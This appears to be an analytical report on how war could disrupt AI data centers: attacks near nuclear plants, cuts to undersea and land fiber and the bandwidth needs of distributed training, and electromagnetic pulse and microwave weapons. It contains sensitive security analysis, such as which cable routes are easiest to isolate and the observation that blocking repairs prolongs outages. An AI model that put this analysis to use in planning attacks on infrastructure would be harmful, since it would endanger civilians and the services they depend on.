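Damage to power lines has been the main danger at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The plant had ten outside lines before the invasion and now has one, according to *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026). The main line failed on March 24, 2026. Crews fixed it by late June, but damage to a substation 100 kilometers away still kept it from carrying power (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026).

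Total losses of outside power have become much more frequent. The 12th came in December 2025, after almost four years of war, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. Another 16 followed between mid-April and late November 2026. Many of the losses were short, but one lasted a month in the autumn of 2025 and another lasted 18 days in August and September 2026.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's 28th loss of outside power began on November 25, 2026. Four diesel generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two to save fuel. They also turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, restarting the pumps only when the water got too warm. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. Outside power returned on December 5, after eleven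 days, when a local ceasefire let crews repair the line. It was the ninth such ceasefire the IAEA had arranged, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

The plant could ration its cooling this way only because its reactors had been off for so long. By the Way–Wigner formula, each reactor now produces about one-seventieth of the heat it produced a day after shutdown. A plant that had been running until the attack would need continuous cooling, so it would use up its diesel much faster.

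Diesel is also hard to deliver. Nuclear Engineering International reported in August that the last delivery had arrived in March and that fighting had delayed the next one since May. Staff raised the water level in all six spent fuel pools so that the water would take longer to boil if the generators ran out of diesel.

In June 2023, an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam and drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russia controlled the dam, and most outside evidence points to Russian responsibility, which Moscow denies. The plant still had a cooling pond, and staff dug 11 wells that supply about 250 tonnes of water an hour, enough for six reactors in shutdown. A single reactor at full power would evaporate roughly ten times as much, so the plant cannot return to normal operation without a much larger water supply.

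Drones have also hit the plant itself, striking a reactor building in April 2024 without endangering the reactor and damaging a turbine on May 30, 2026. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for such attacks. According to Kommersant, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi says the agency does not name those responsible because it cannot verify many of the two sides' claims. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against nuclear power, attributes several line failures to Russian shelling across the Dnipro River. The August and November breaks were both on the Ukrainian-held northern side of the river, which makes Russian fire the likelier cause but doesn't prove it.

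The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has not released radioactive material or lost reactor cooling. *Zaporizhzhia NPP loses external power — again* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the plant's Russian-installed director acknowledged an earlier plan to host a cryptocurrency mining farm there.

### Chornobyl, Bushehr and Barakah

On February 14, 2025, a drone pierced the steel shelter over the Chornobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. The roof's insulation smoldered for about three weeks. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, but in December the IAEA found that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, though its load-bearing structure had no permanent damage. The shelter cost about €1.5 billion, far more than the drone. No electricity supply depended on the site, so if the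 attacker meant to hit the shelter, it gained little beyond imposing a large repair bill on Ukraine and its donors.

Bushehr is Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, with one reactor of the same general type as Zaporizhzhia's. In June 2025 an Israeli military spokesman said Israel had struck the plant, but the military then called the statement a mistake. In March 2026 a projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor, the IAEA confirmed, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. By April 4 four strikes had hit on or near the site, and a fragment from the last one had killed a worker, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). The reactor was undamaged.

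Accounts of the fighting in July are less clear. On July 9, a provincial official said that an American projectile had hit the plant's perimeter (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Grossi said the next day that the IAEA had observed attacks only in the plant's vicinity (Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026)). A week later, Iran's state broadcaster rejected a report that American strikes had damaged the plant (Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026)). All three statements could be true if the projectile landed at the edge of the site, but no public evidence establishes that it did.

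On May 17, 2026, three drones entered the UAE from the west. The UAE intercepted two, and the third set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant. Unit 3, one of the plant's four reactors, lost outside power and switched to emergency diesel generators. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. The UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq, according to an AFP report published by Space War, *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety": IAEA*. *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an IAEA mission in October confirmed that the operators had restored outside power "within a short period".

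Grossi expects engineers to re-examine the layout of outside power lines. He said some plants' connections do not allow for frequent losses of power, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026).

### Article 56

Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the attack may release dangerous forces (here, radioactive material) and cause severe losses among civilians. The prohibition applies even when these installations are military objectives. It also covers other military objectives at or near them, on the same condition. A co-located data center that served an army would therefore be protected if an attack on it could cause such a release.

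A nuclear station loses its protection under Article 56 only if it supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A similar exception applies to military objectives nearby. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid a release of radioactive material. The article also bans reprisals against these sites and requires governments to try not to put military objectives near them. It probably doesn't cover a substation 100 kilometers away, although damage to one has kept Zaporizhzhia's main power line out of service.

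Russia, Ukraine, China and the UAE are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Britain and France joined but declined, in their reservations, to guarantee absolute protection. A party is bound toward a non-party only if the non-party accepts and applies the protocol. Article 56 therefore applies as treaty law between Russia and Ukraine, but it would not apply in a war between the United States and China unless Washington accepted it. The United States holds that such attacks fall under the ordinary rules on military objectives and excessive civilian harm, which would still forbid many of them.

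### Does a reactor protect the data center next to it?

An attacker might spare a data center next to a nuclear plant for fear of releasing radioactive material, and there is some evidence for this. The United States bombed three Iranian uranium facilities in June 2025, and an attack wrecked a heavy water plant in March 2026, but none of these sites could melt down. The Bushehr nuclear power plant, which could melt down, survived with its reactor undamaged. Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power plants has not wrecked a reactor either.

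Fear of a radioactive release may not be the only reason attackers have not destroyed the reactors at Bushehr and Zaporizhzhia. Bushehr depends on Russian specialists, and killing them could have drawn Moscow into the war. Russia wants to keep Zaporizhzhia.

Whatever spared the reactors gave much less protection to the structures around them. If a campus the size of Abilene's, roughly two kilometers across, were built beside a reactor, most of its buildings would be farther from the reactor than the structure destroyed at Bushehr was. An attacker with accurate weapons might judge that it could hit the data center without endangering the reactor. At Barakah, the attackers were willing to send explosive drones toward a working nuclear plant, assuming they meant to hit it.

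Co-location with a nuclear plant probably protects a data center more in peacetime than in war. The risk of a nuclear accident would make it harder to carry out the strikes that MAIM envisages without starting a wider war, so co-location could make threats of such strikes somewhat less credible. It would do little to discourage cyberattacks or attacks on distant power lines.

Conversely, military users in a data center might make the reactor that powers it a likelier target. Under Article 56, a reactor that directly powered an army's computers might lose its special protection. But the attacker would also have to show that it had no other feasible way to stop the reactor from supporting the army, and it could usually attack the data center or its power connection instead. No nuclear plant is known to have been attacked because of a data center. In July, however, Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain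 site in what it said was retaliation for the strike on the Darkhovin nuclear plant.

The more realistic danger is that the data center could attract an attack that harms the reactor by accident, if a weapon misses or the strike cuts the plant's outside power. This danger is better supported than the hope that a reactor will protect the data center, because Zaporizhzhia and Barakah both lost outside power without any damage to a reactor.

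An accident would also threaten the data center. Evacuation plans for American nuclear plants cover a radius of about 16 kilometers, and a serious release could keep staff away from undamaged chips for months or years. A developer that buys nuclear power over the grid can avoid this risk by building its data center farther away.

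## Cutting fiber and undersea cables

A campus with power, cooling and working chips still cannot serve distant users if its network links fail. These links are fiber-optic cables, which carry data as pulses of light overland or along the seabed. The effect of a broken cable depends on what the campus is doing and how many other routes it has.

### What the outside links carry

When a developer trains a model on a single campus, most of the traffic stays on the campus, and the run can do without long-distance links once its data is on site. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) gives typical speeds of over 400 gigabits per second between machines in a modern data center, with delays of a few microseconds. Long-distance links have much less bandwidth, and their delays are thousands of times longer.

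Training across several sites, by contrast, requires the sites to exchange data throughout the run. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step, the sites combine their proposed changes to the parameters to keep the copies identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model, and exchanges may occur every few seconds.

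Inference for distant users needs a link for every question and answer, but text takes up very little space.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives figures for an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 100 days. Each training step takes about five seconds. Each pair of neighboring sites needs a link of 6 petabits per second to keep the data exchange between sites to a quarter of a second. Distance adds little delay, since light covers the whole route in 24 milliseconds.

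If the same run took place on one campus, its outside link would only have to deliver the training data. At four bytes per token, the data would total 8 petabytes, which would require about 7 Gbps over 100 days. For inference, a model that writes a thousand words, or about 6,000 characters, in ten seconds produces roughly 5 kilobits per second, so a million such answers at once need about 5 Gbps.

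| Work | What crosses the link | Bandwidth needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on one campus | 8 petabytes of data over 100 days | about 7 Gbps |
| Training across 23 sites | An exchange the size of the model every 5 seconds | 6,000,000 Gbps between neighbors |
| Text inference | A million answers at once | about 5 Gbps |

A single link in Epoch's network would therefore carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and nearly as much as all the world's international traffic. Mauldin (2025), in *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, puts that traffic at just over 6.4 petabits per second. Epoch estimates that the whole network would still add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

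The inference figure excludes images, long documents and the overhead of sending data over the internet. Even if these raised it a hundredfold, to 500 Gbps, multi-site training would still need 12,000 times as much bandwidth. The gap is smaller for training methods designed to save bandwidth. In an illustrative calculation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inference uses about 85 kilobytes per second between groups of chips, while distributed training uses 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much.

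A link can be fast enough to serve text but too slow to deliver a new model. Loading a large Llama model over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take about 75 days, according to the same work. A data center that may have to rely on an emergency link should therefore already have its models on site.

### Can multi-site training survive a cut?

Companies already train AI models across multiple buildings. A cluster of over 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The paper's design keeps each copy of the model within one building, where delays are shortest, and uses the links between nearby buildings only to combine results. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance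 network that joins these sites and lets the company move different kinds of AI work among them.

If an enemy cut such a link, the public internet could not replace it at full speed. The developer could pause the run, give each site separate work, or have the sites exchange results less often. The last option uses a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps before synchronizing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers let sites train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. Synchronizing 500 times less often would reduce the bandwidth needed on Epoch's 6-petabit-per-second link to 12,000 Gbps, which a single modern cable could carry.

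More recent versions need even less bandwidth. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), keeping the chips busy 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model takes 198 Gbps with ordinary data parallelism, 3.3 Gbps with the new method, and 0.84 Gbps when the new method also compresses its messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps and matched the quality of single-site training. If one site dropped out, the run lost only that site's work since the last exchange.

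These models are tiny by current standards, and saving bandwidth makes training less efficient. Epoch cites a finding that going from one DiLoCo site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. A developer would accept that loss for a few days to keep a run going, but would probably not choose it permanently if it could afford dedicated fiber.

### Accidental faults and repair ships

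The industry's International Cable Protection Committee counts 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year, and fishing gear and ships' anchors cause 70% to 80% of them, according to Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the annual number of faults stayed about the same from 2014 to 2025, even though the total length of cable grew considerably. An accident with fishing gear or an anchor is therefore the most likely explanation for any particular break, even in a tense region.

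To repair a cable, a ship finds the damaged section, lifts it, splices in a new piece and lowers it again, and it may have to hold its position for days. About 60 ships lay and maintain the world's cables, and fewer than 20 of them do only repairs. If 20 ships handled every fault, each would repair eight to ten a year. That is manageable when the faults are spread around the world, but several cuts in one region could overwhelm the ships nearby.

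Getting permission to enter a country's waters can take longer than repairing the cable. Sheryl Ong, of the cable ship company Global Marine, told Scientific American that government approval can take a month or more. In a war, shipowners and insurers also have to decide whether the crew would be safe.

### Matsu and the Red Sea

In February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu Islands, home to about 14,000 people, lost both undersea cables connecting them to the main island. Taiwanese officials blamed a Chinese fishing boat for the first cut and a Chinese cargo ship for the second, six days later, but did not show that either crew had acted deliberately. A microwave radio link carried a small fraction of the usual traffic, so residents could communicate, but slowly. The first repair was finished at the end of March, about 50 days after the second cut.

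The Red Sea cuts affected far more people but isolated few of them. In February 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked a cargo ship, which drifted for two weeks with its anchor dragging before it sank. The ship damaged three cables, and repairs took six months, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026). The Hong Kong operator HGC estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the data traffic through the Red Sea. Operators rerouted traffic through other cables, sending some of it eastward around the world. The cable damage looks like a side effect of the attack, and the Houthis denied targeting the cables.

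In September 2025, four more Red Sea cables failed. Internet service slowed in Pakistan, India and the Gulf. Microsoft warned Azure cloud users that traffic through the Middle East could be slower, and rerouted it without a general outage. The cable committee suspected a ship's anchor, and nobody has shown that the damage was intentional. Mauldin reports that repairing three of the cables took five months. The fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

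Both repairs took months because of the fighting in Yemen and restrictions on permits. Cable companies have also delayed several new systems meant to cross the Red Sea, so the route has less spare capacity for the next break.

### The Baltic and France

Ships damaged Baltic cables on several occasions between October 2023 and January 2025. Three of these cases involved more than one cable.

| Date | Telecoms cables | Repair of telecoms cables | Finding on intent |
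| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | At least 2 | Weeks | China called it an accident; Hong Kong later charged the captain |
| November 2024 | 2 | About 10 days | Swedish investigators could not decide |
| December 2024 | 4 | Weeks | Finnish court dismissed the case |
| January 2025 | 1 | About a month | Swedish prosecutors found no sabotage |

Few internet users noticed the cable cuts. One of the cables cut in November 2024 carried about a third of Lithuania's international capacity, but operators quickly moved the traffic to other routes. The damage to energy infrastructure lasted longer. The October 2023 incident also broke a gas pipeline, and the December 2024 incident broke a power cable between Finland and Estonia that took about six months to repair.

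Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers of the tanker *Eagle S* over the December damage, but in October 2025 the Helsinki District Court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside its territorial waters. The court therefore did not decide whether they had acted deliberately, and prosecutors appealed. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58* to three years in prison for deliberately cutting a cable serving Taiwan's Penghu Islands.

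Intent was much clearer in France. On the night of July 28, 2024, during the Paris Olympics, saboteurs cut long-distance land fiber in about six departments. Accidents rarely cut several companies' cables across a country within a few hours, so the timing alone pointed to sabotage. The cuts slowed or interrupted service for some customers of SFR, Free and other operators, but the Games continued. Operators rerouted traffic while crews made repairs, and most service returned within a day or so.

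The length of these outages depended mainly on how easily crews could reach the damage. A crew can drive to a broken land cable, and a ship can usually reach a broken undersea cable in the Baltic within days. The same kind of undersea fault took months to fix in the Red Sea, so an attacker gains more by keeping repair crews away than by cutting more cables.

### Iran's threat to Gulf cables

In May 2026, Iranian officials and state-linked media floated plans to charge fees on the cables under the Strait of Hormuz and put Iranian companies in charge of repairs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in mid-October that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. On October 21, a senior Revolutionary Guards officer said Iran could target seven cables.

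Two days later, Reuters reported that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if war resumed. One of its two anonymous Iranian sources said that Iran would try to prolong the disruption by preventing repairs (The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026)). According to Mauldin, only one of the regional repair company's five ships was inside the Gulf in March. If the strait were closed, that ship would have to do every repair in the Gulf.

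Reports of what happened next are mostly suspicion. On October 27, accounts tied to the Iranian government shared an AI-generated video of an attack on cables (Mok, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Cut Undersea Internet Cables*). In early November, the Israeli company Windward said it had tracked at least four ships behaving oddly near cables in the Gulf of Oman, including three tankers under American sanctions and an Iranian fishing boat. Windward thought they might be mapping the routes or preparing an attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*. The article mentions no damage. Ships loiter for many reasons, and the tankers may have been hiding illegal oil sales.

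A successful attack would affect the region much more than the rest of the world. TeleGeography counts six active cables in the strait, while the cable committee counts five. Together they carry less than 1% of international bandwidth, and a committee official told The National (2026) that some media reports overstated the danger to the global internet. Red Sea cables carry about 3% of international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions, so Iran could do more harm there with Houthi help.

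Mauldin describes several alternatives to the cables through the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar all have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait also has one to Iraq. Most of the UAE's cables come ashore outside the strait, and most Saudi bandwidth arrives through the Red Sea. But the land routes may be too small to carry all the traffic, and an enemy can attack them too. The Jerusalem Post says that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on the Hormuz cables, which is less reliable than Mauldin's account because Mauldin traces the other routes.

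Iran has reasons not to attack the cables. They run close together and some serve Iran, so an attack could damage its own connections. Alex Vatanka, of the Middle East Institute, thinks Iran is making the threats so that Gulf governments and American companies will press President Trump not to resume the war. If so, the threats may already help Iran without it cutting any cables. They may also encourage companies to build more routes. Microsoft plans to spend over $400 million on cables and land links in the Middle East by 2030.

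### Where a cut would isolate compute

A small island with one or two cables is the easiest place to isolate. Taiwan is much harder to isolate because it has more than a dozen international cables, but it has no land route, and repair ships could not work safely during a Chinese blockade. According to the Modern War Institute article, companies are building new data centers and cable connections in southern Taiwan. If China cut all the cables, those data centers could still serve people on the island and train models on data already stored there. Foreign customers would have to rely on satellites and radio, which could carry some text but not the large transfers that a cloud region normally handles.

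The Gulf is between these extremes. If Iran damaged the Hormuz cables and the Houthis damaged those in the Red Sea, the remaining land routes would be congested. Operators of a campus in Abu Dhabi could probably still answer text questions from abroad if they gave that traffic priority, since a million simultaneous answers need only about 5 Gbps. They could not train a large model jointly with a campus in the United States by the ordinary method. Unlike Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, a cable cut would leave the chips and data intact, and the campus could resume normal operation once the cables were repaired.

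Cutting undersea cables would do much less to compute in the continental United States or China. Both have dense land fiber networks, and most of their data centers are within their borders, near many of their users. An American campus that lost its overseas links could keep training models and serving Americans, but users in Europe or Asia would have slower service or none. The big cloud and internet companies also have many alternative routes. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that these companies and AI companies together used 75% of the world's international capacity in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are now building private networks between their important data centers.

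Those private networks could be the weakest part of American connectivity if developers come to depend on training across distant sites. Based on Epoch's cost estimate for a gigawatt campus, a broken link that left ten gigawatts of chips idle would waste over $200 million a day. But repairs on land usually take hours or days, and the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime. To delay a model by months, an attacker would have to keep cutting fiber inside the United States faster than crews could repair it, even after the first cut had alerted the police.

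## Electromagnetic pulse and high-power microwave weapons

Electromagnetic weapons create voltages and currents that electronics can't withstand, so they can damage chips that cutting a campus's cables would leave intact. One kind, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), is the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, and it can cover an area the size of a large country. The other, a high-power microwave (HPM) weapon, is a non-nuclear device that disrupts or damages electronics with a beam or pulse of radio energy, usually at short range. People often call both "EMP", but they differ so much that evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

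### The three phases of HEMP

Engineers divide HEMP into an early, an intermediate and a late phase, which they label E1, E2 and E3.

E1 begins when gamma rays from the explosion hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a radio pulse. This happens almost simultaneously across a huge layer of air, so the pulse reaches everything within sight of the explosion. *The Potential for Long-Term and Large-Scale Disruptions to the Bulk–Power System* (Horton, 2017) puts the peak field at 50,000 volts per meter, with a rise time of about 2.5 billionths of a second. Randy Horton manages HEMP research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American organization funded partly by utilities. E1 can enter a device directly or through its cables, which act as antennas. It mostly threatens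 small electronics, such as computers and control systems.

E2 comes from gamma rays scattered in the air and gamma rays produced by the explosion's neutrons. It resembles lightning but is much weaker, and EPRI expects it to do no damage to high-voltage transmission systems.

E3 is slower. The explosion creates a bubble of electrically charged gas that pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and the field takes seconds to minutes to recover. The changing magnetic field creates a weak electric field along the ground, so longer conductors pick up more voltage. At 24 volts per kilometer, the figure EPRI used in 2017, a 200-kilometer power line would pick up 4,800 volts and a two-meter server rack about 0.05 volts.

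| Phase | Peak field | Duration | Main equipment at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | up to 50,000 volts per meter | under a millionth of a second | Computers, control systems, protective relays |
| E2 | about 100 volts per meter | up to a hundredth of a second | Little on the transmission system |
| E3 | tens of volts per kilometer | seconds to minutes | Long power lines and large transformers |

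E3 drives a nearly steady current through transformers, which are designed for alternating current. This current magnetizes a transformer's iron core until it can't work properly for part of each cycle. The transformer then heats up and puts extra load on the grid, which lowers the voltage. If this happens to enough transformers at once, the grid's voltage can collapse and cause a blackout, even if every transformer survives. Severe solar storms have a similar effect, though E3 can be much stronger and is over within minutes.

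### The 1962 tests

The direct evidence on HEMP comes mostly from American and Soviet nuclear tests in 1962. On the night of July 8, the United States exploded a weapon 400 kilometers above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. Streetlights went out on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, about 1,300 kilometers away.

Vittitoe (1989), of Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* that the pulse was responsible. About 300 lights failed, roughly 1% of those then in use. They were on 30 circuits, whereas a severe storm typically knocked out about four. The failed part was a coin-sized device similar to a fuse. Vittitoe estimated that the pulse put about 950 volts across it on one circuit, while such devices broke down at 1,000 to 1,200 volts. The pulse was therefore close to the minimum needed to do damage, which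 would explain why most circuits survived. The pulse started a spark, and the circuit's own electricity then supplied most of the energy that melted the device.

Starfish Prime damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society. Radiation trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, not the pulse on the ground, caused the damage.

The Soviet Union tested weapons above Kazakhstan, which had more equipment on the ground. Two Russian military scientists described an October 1962 test to American colleagues, as recorded in *US-Russian meeting* (Seguine, 1995). They said E1 damaged a 550-kilometer overhead communications line and diesel generators at military sites. E3 caused a 1,000-kilometer buried cable to shut off automatically, and staff had to reset it by hand. The evidence is strongest for the overhead line, because an engineering journal later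 published an analysis of its failure, *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai et al., 1998).

There is much less evidence that the pulse destroyed a power station in the city of Karaganda. In *Soviet Test 184*, Emanuelson, an electrical engineer, found several sources for a fire there but only one for the plant's destruction, a phrase in Seguine's notes. Emanuelson also describes the buried cable as a power line and finds its reported length implausible. Seguine's notes list the cable with telecommunications lines, for which that length would be plausible.

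The tests showed that HEMP can break working equipment hundreds of kilometers away. They are less useful for predicting damage today because equipment in 1962 contained few of the delicate microelectronics that now run power stations and data centers.

### How long would the lights stay out?

The most influential warning came from the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) warned that one attack could leave large parts of the electrical system out of service for months to a year or more, and that many people might die as a result.

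The Commission exposed common industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and every system it tested failed in some way. Some failures were partial, such as a device losing one connection but keeping another, and the simulator did not reproduce every feature of a real pulse. The Commission mainly feared that the phases would make each other worse. E1 could disable the relays that detect faults and disconnect equipment, leaving transformers unprotected against E3 and the surges of a collapsing grid. Control failures during shutdown might also damage power stations. After an ordinary blackout, operators restart the grid with help from neighbors that still have power. The Commission thought restarting it after a HEMP attack would take weeks to months at best, because the blackout would be so large.

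EPRI's studies were more reassuring. In 2017, EPRI modeled an explosion above each of 11 places in the United States. Hundreds to thousands of transformers carried large currents, but only 3 to 14 were at risk of heat damage, compared with up to 100 in a 2010 study by the engineering firm Metatech. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* summarizes the full 2019 study. E1 could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in one of the country's large grids, or 15% for a more severe pulse. E3 could black out several states, but EPRI found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting years.

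The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) strongly criticized these conclusions. The task force, whose members come from the military, government, universities and industry, wanted policymakers to rely on the EMP Commission instead. The two sides differ mainly in their assumptions.

| Assumption | EPRI, 2019 | Its critics |
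| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak E3 field | about 35 volts per kilometer | 85 volts per kilometer |
| Surge at which relays start to fail | 15,000 volts | 3,000 to 5,000 volts |
| Nuclear explosions | one | possibly several |
| Parts of the grid | transmission only | power plants and local networks too |

The critics' figure of 85 volts per kilometer comes from the EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017), which is based on measurements from two of the Soviet tests. Currents in power lines rise in proportion to the E3 field, so they would be about 2.4 times as large at 85 volts per kilometer as at 35. EPRI reached much the same conclusion about transformers at 24 and 35 volts per kilometer, but that does not show what would happen at 85.

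The task force also points to the 2003 blackout, which began when trees touched power lines and ended with the loss of more than 70,000 MW. In EPRI's model, a nuclear attack on the same grid removed only about 28,000 MW. Software faults and operators' mistakes helped the 2003 failure spread, so the comparison is not decisive. But a HEMP attack would damage control equipment in many places at once, so the resulting failure seems unlikely to spread less than the one in 2003.

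EPRI's forecast of a quick recovery is also conditional. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* quotes EPRI as expecting recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, "provided that mitigations specific to the initial pulse are deployed". Utilities had barely started to install these mitigations; *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research* (Horton, 2019) describes trials in 19 substations.

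Later research has filled some gaps without settling the dispute. In January 2021 a memo from the US energy secretary recommended standard E1, E2 and E3 pulses for assessing civilian infrastructure (Brouillette, 2021, in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks*). Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has studied the power plants that EPRI left out. It was especially concerned about hydroelectric plants, which usually restart the grid after a wide blackout, and about the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. Sandia Lab News (2024) warns that losing communications with many substations at once could cause failures across a large region. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes a computer model that several national laboratories are building because the American grid's vulnerability is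 "not well known".

EPRI makes its strongest case about transformers, and its conclusions are less reliable for anything it did not model. A blackout across several states looks likely after a HEMP attack. Power could be out for months, particularly if many relays fail and even a few dozen transformers need replacing, because new transformers now typically take more than two years to arrive.

An AI campus with its own gas plant would be less exposed to E3, because it could disconnect from the long lines. E1 would still reach its computers and the controls of its turbines and cooling equipment. EPRI and its critics disagree about the grid, so neither side's estimates cover the share of a campus's chips that would survive.

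### Microwave weapons and distance

An HPM weapon sends out radio energy in a beam, much as a radar does, and the beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance, the beam is twice as wide and twice as high, so the same power covers four times the area and each square meter receives a quarter as much. The power density is proportional to *P*/*R*², where *P* is the power sent out and *R* is the distance.

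Suppose a microwave weapon can disable a device from at most 500 meters away. At 5 kilometers, the device would receive one-hundredth of the power per square meter, so the weapon would need to be 100 times as powerful. If the device is inside a building that blocks 99% of the power, the original weapon has to come within 50 meters. HEMP weakens much more slowly with distance because its source is a layer of the atmosphere hundreds of kilometers across.

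The best-known public test against computers took place in Utah in October 2012, when the US Air Force and Boeing flew a missile called CHAMP past seven targets in about an hour. Boeing said the first burst shut down rows of desktop computers in a two-story building, along with the cameras recording the test. This is good evidence that microwaves can disrupt computers indoors. But Boeing's account omits the distance and how many computers worked again after a restart, so the test may have shown only a short interruption.

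Most HPM systems made public since then are designed to stop drones. In April 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested its THOR system against a swarm in New Mexico and called it very effective, but did not publish how many drones it stopped. The American company Epirus (2025) reports that its Leonidas system disabled all 61 drones in an August 2025 demonstration, 49 of them with a single pulse. Unmanned Airspace reports that American and foreign military observers attended. In December 2025, Leonidas disabled a drone guided through a fiber-optic cable, a type that ordinary radio jamming can't stop (James, 2026, *Epirus Demonstrates Successful HPM Effects Against Fiber-Optic FPV Drones*).

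Lockheed Martin's MORFIUS X-Rotor, unveiled in July, addresses the problem of distance in another way, by carrying the microwave source into the air. The company says it can disable more than 50 drones in one flight and then fly again (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

These are mostly the makers' own figures from planned demonstrations. Even if they prove accurate in combat, they are of little use for predicting effects on data centers. A small drone has hardly any shielding and can crash after a brief fault, whereas a server with the same fault may only need to restart.

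### What would happen to servers?

There is very little public evidence on how these weapons affect servers. ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky* says that the effects of high-power microwaves range from jamming a device to physically destroying it, but that range is too wide to show whether an attack would interrupt service for a minute or disable an entire campus. A metal rack blocks some radio energy, but some can enter through gaps and cables. How much enters depends on the frequency, the angle and the details of the building.

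Tests of HEMP provide limited evidence of how an HPM weapon would affect a data center. The EMP Commission found that E1 often entered control systems through their Ethernet cables, and calculated that a 200-foot cable would pick up a surge about seven times as large as a 25-foot one. AI campuses use a lot of optical fiber for their longer connections, which does not pick up such surges, but they still have copper in their power supplies and inside their racks. The Commission's tests are also almost two decades old, and they used industrial equipment and a different kind of pulse from an HPM weapon's. ORNL's simulations suggest that the amount of HEMP leaking into a building depends on its materials and openings, so results from one data center might not apply to another.

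It is unclear whether a microwave weapon would destroy a hall full of GPUs or whether the racks would protect them. The resulting delay could be only hours if the racks protect the GPUs, but more than a year if the GPUs are destroyed.

### Shielding, filters and cost

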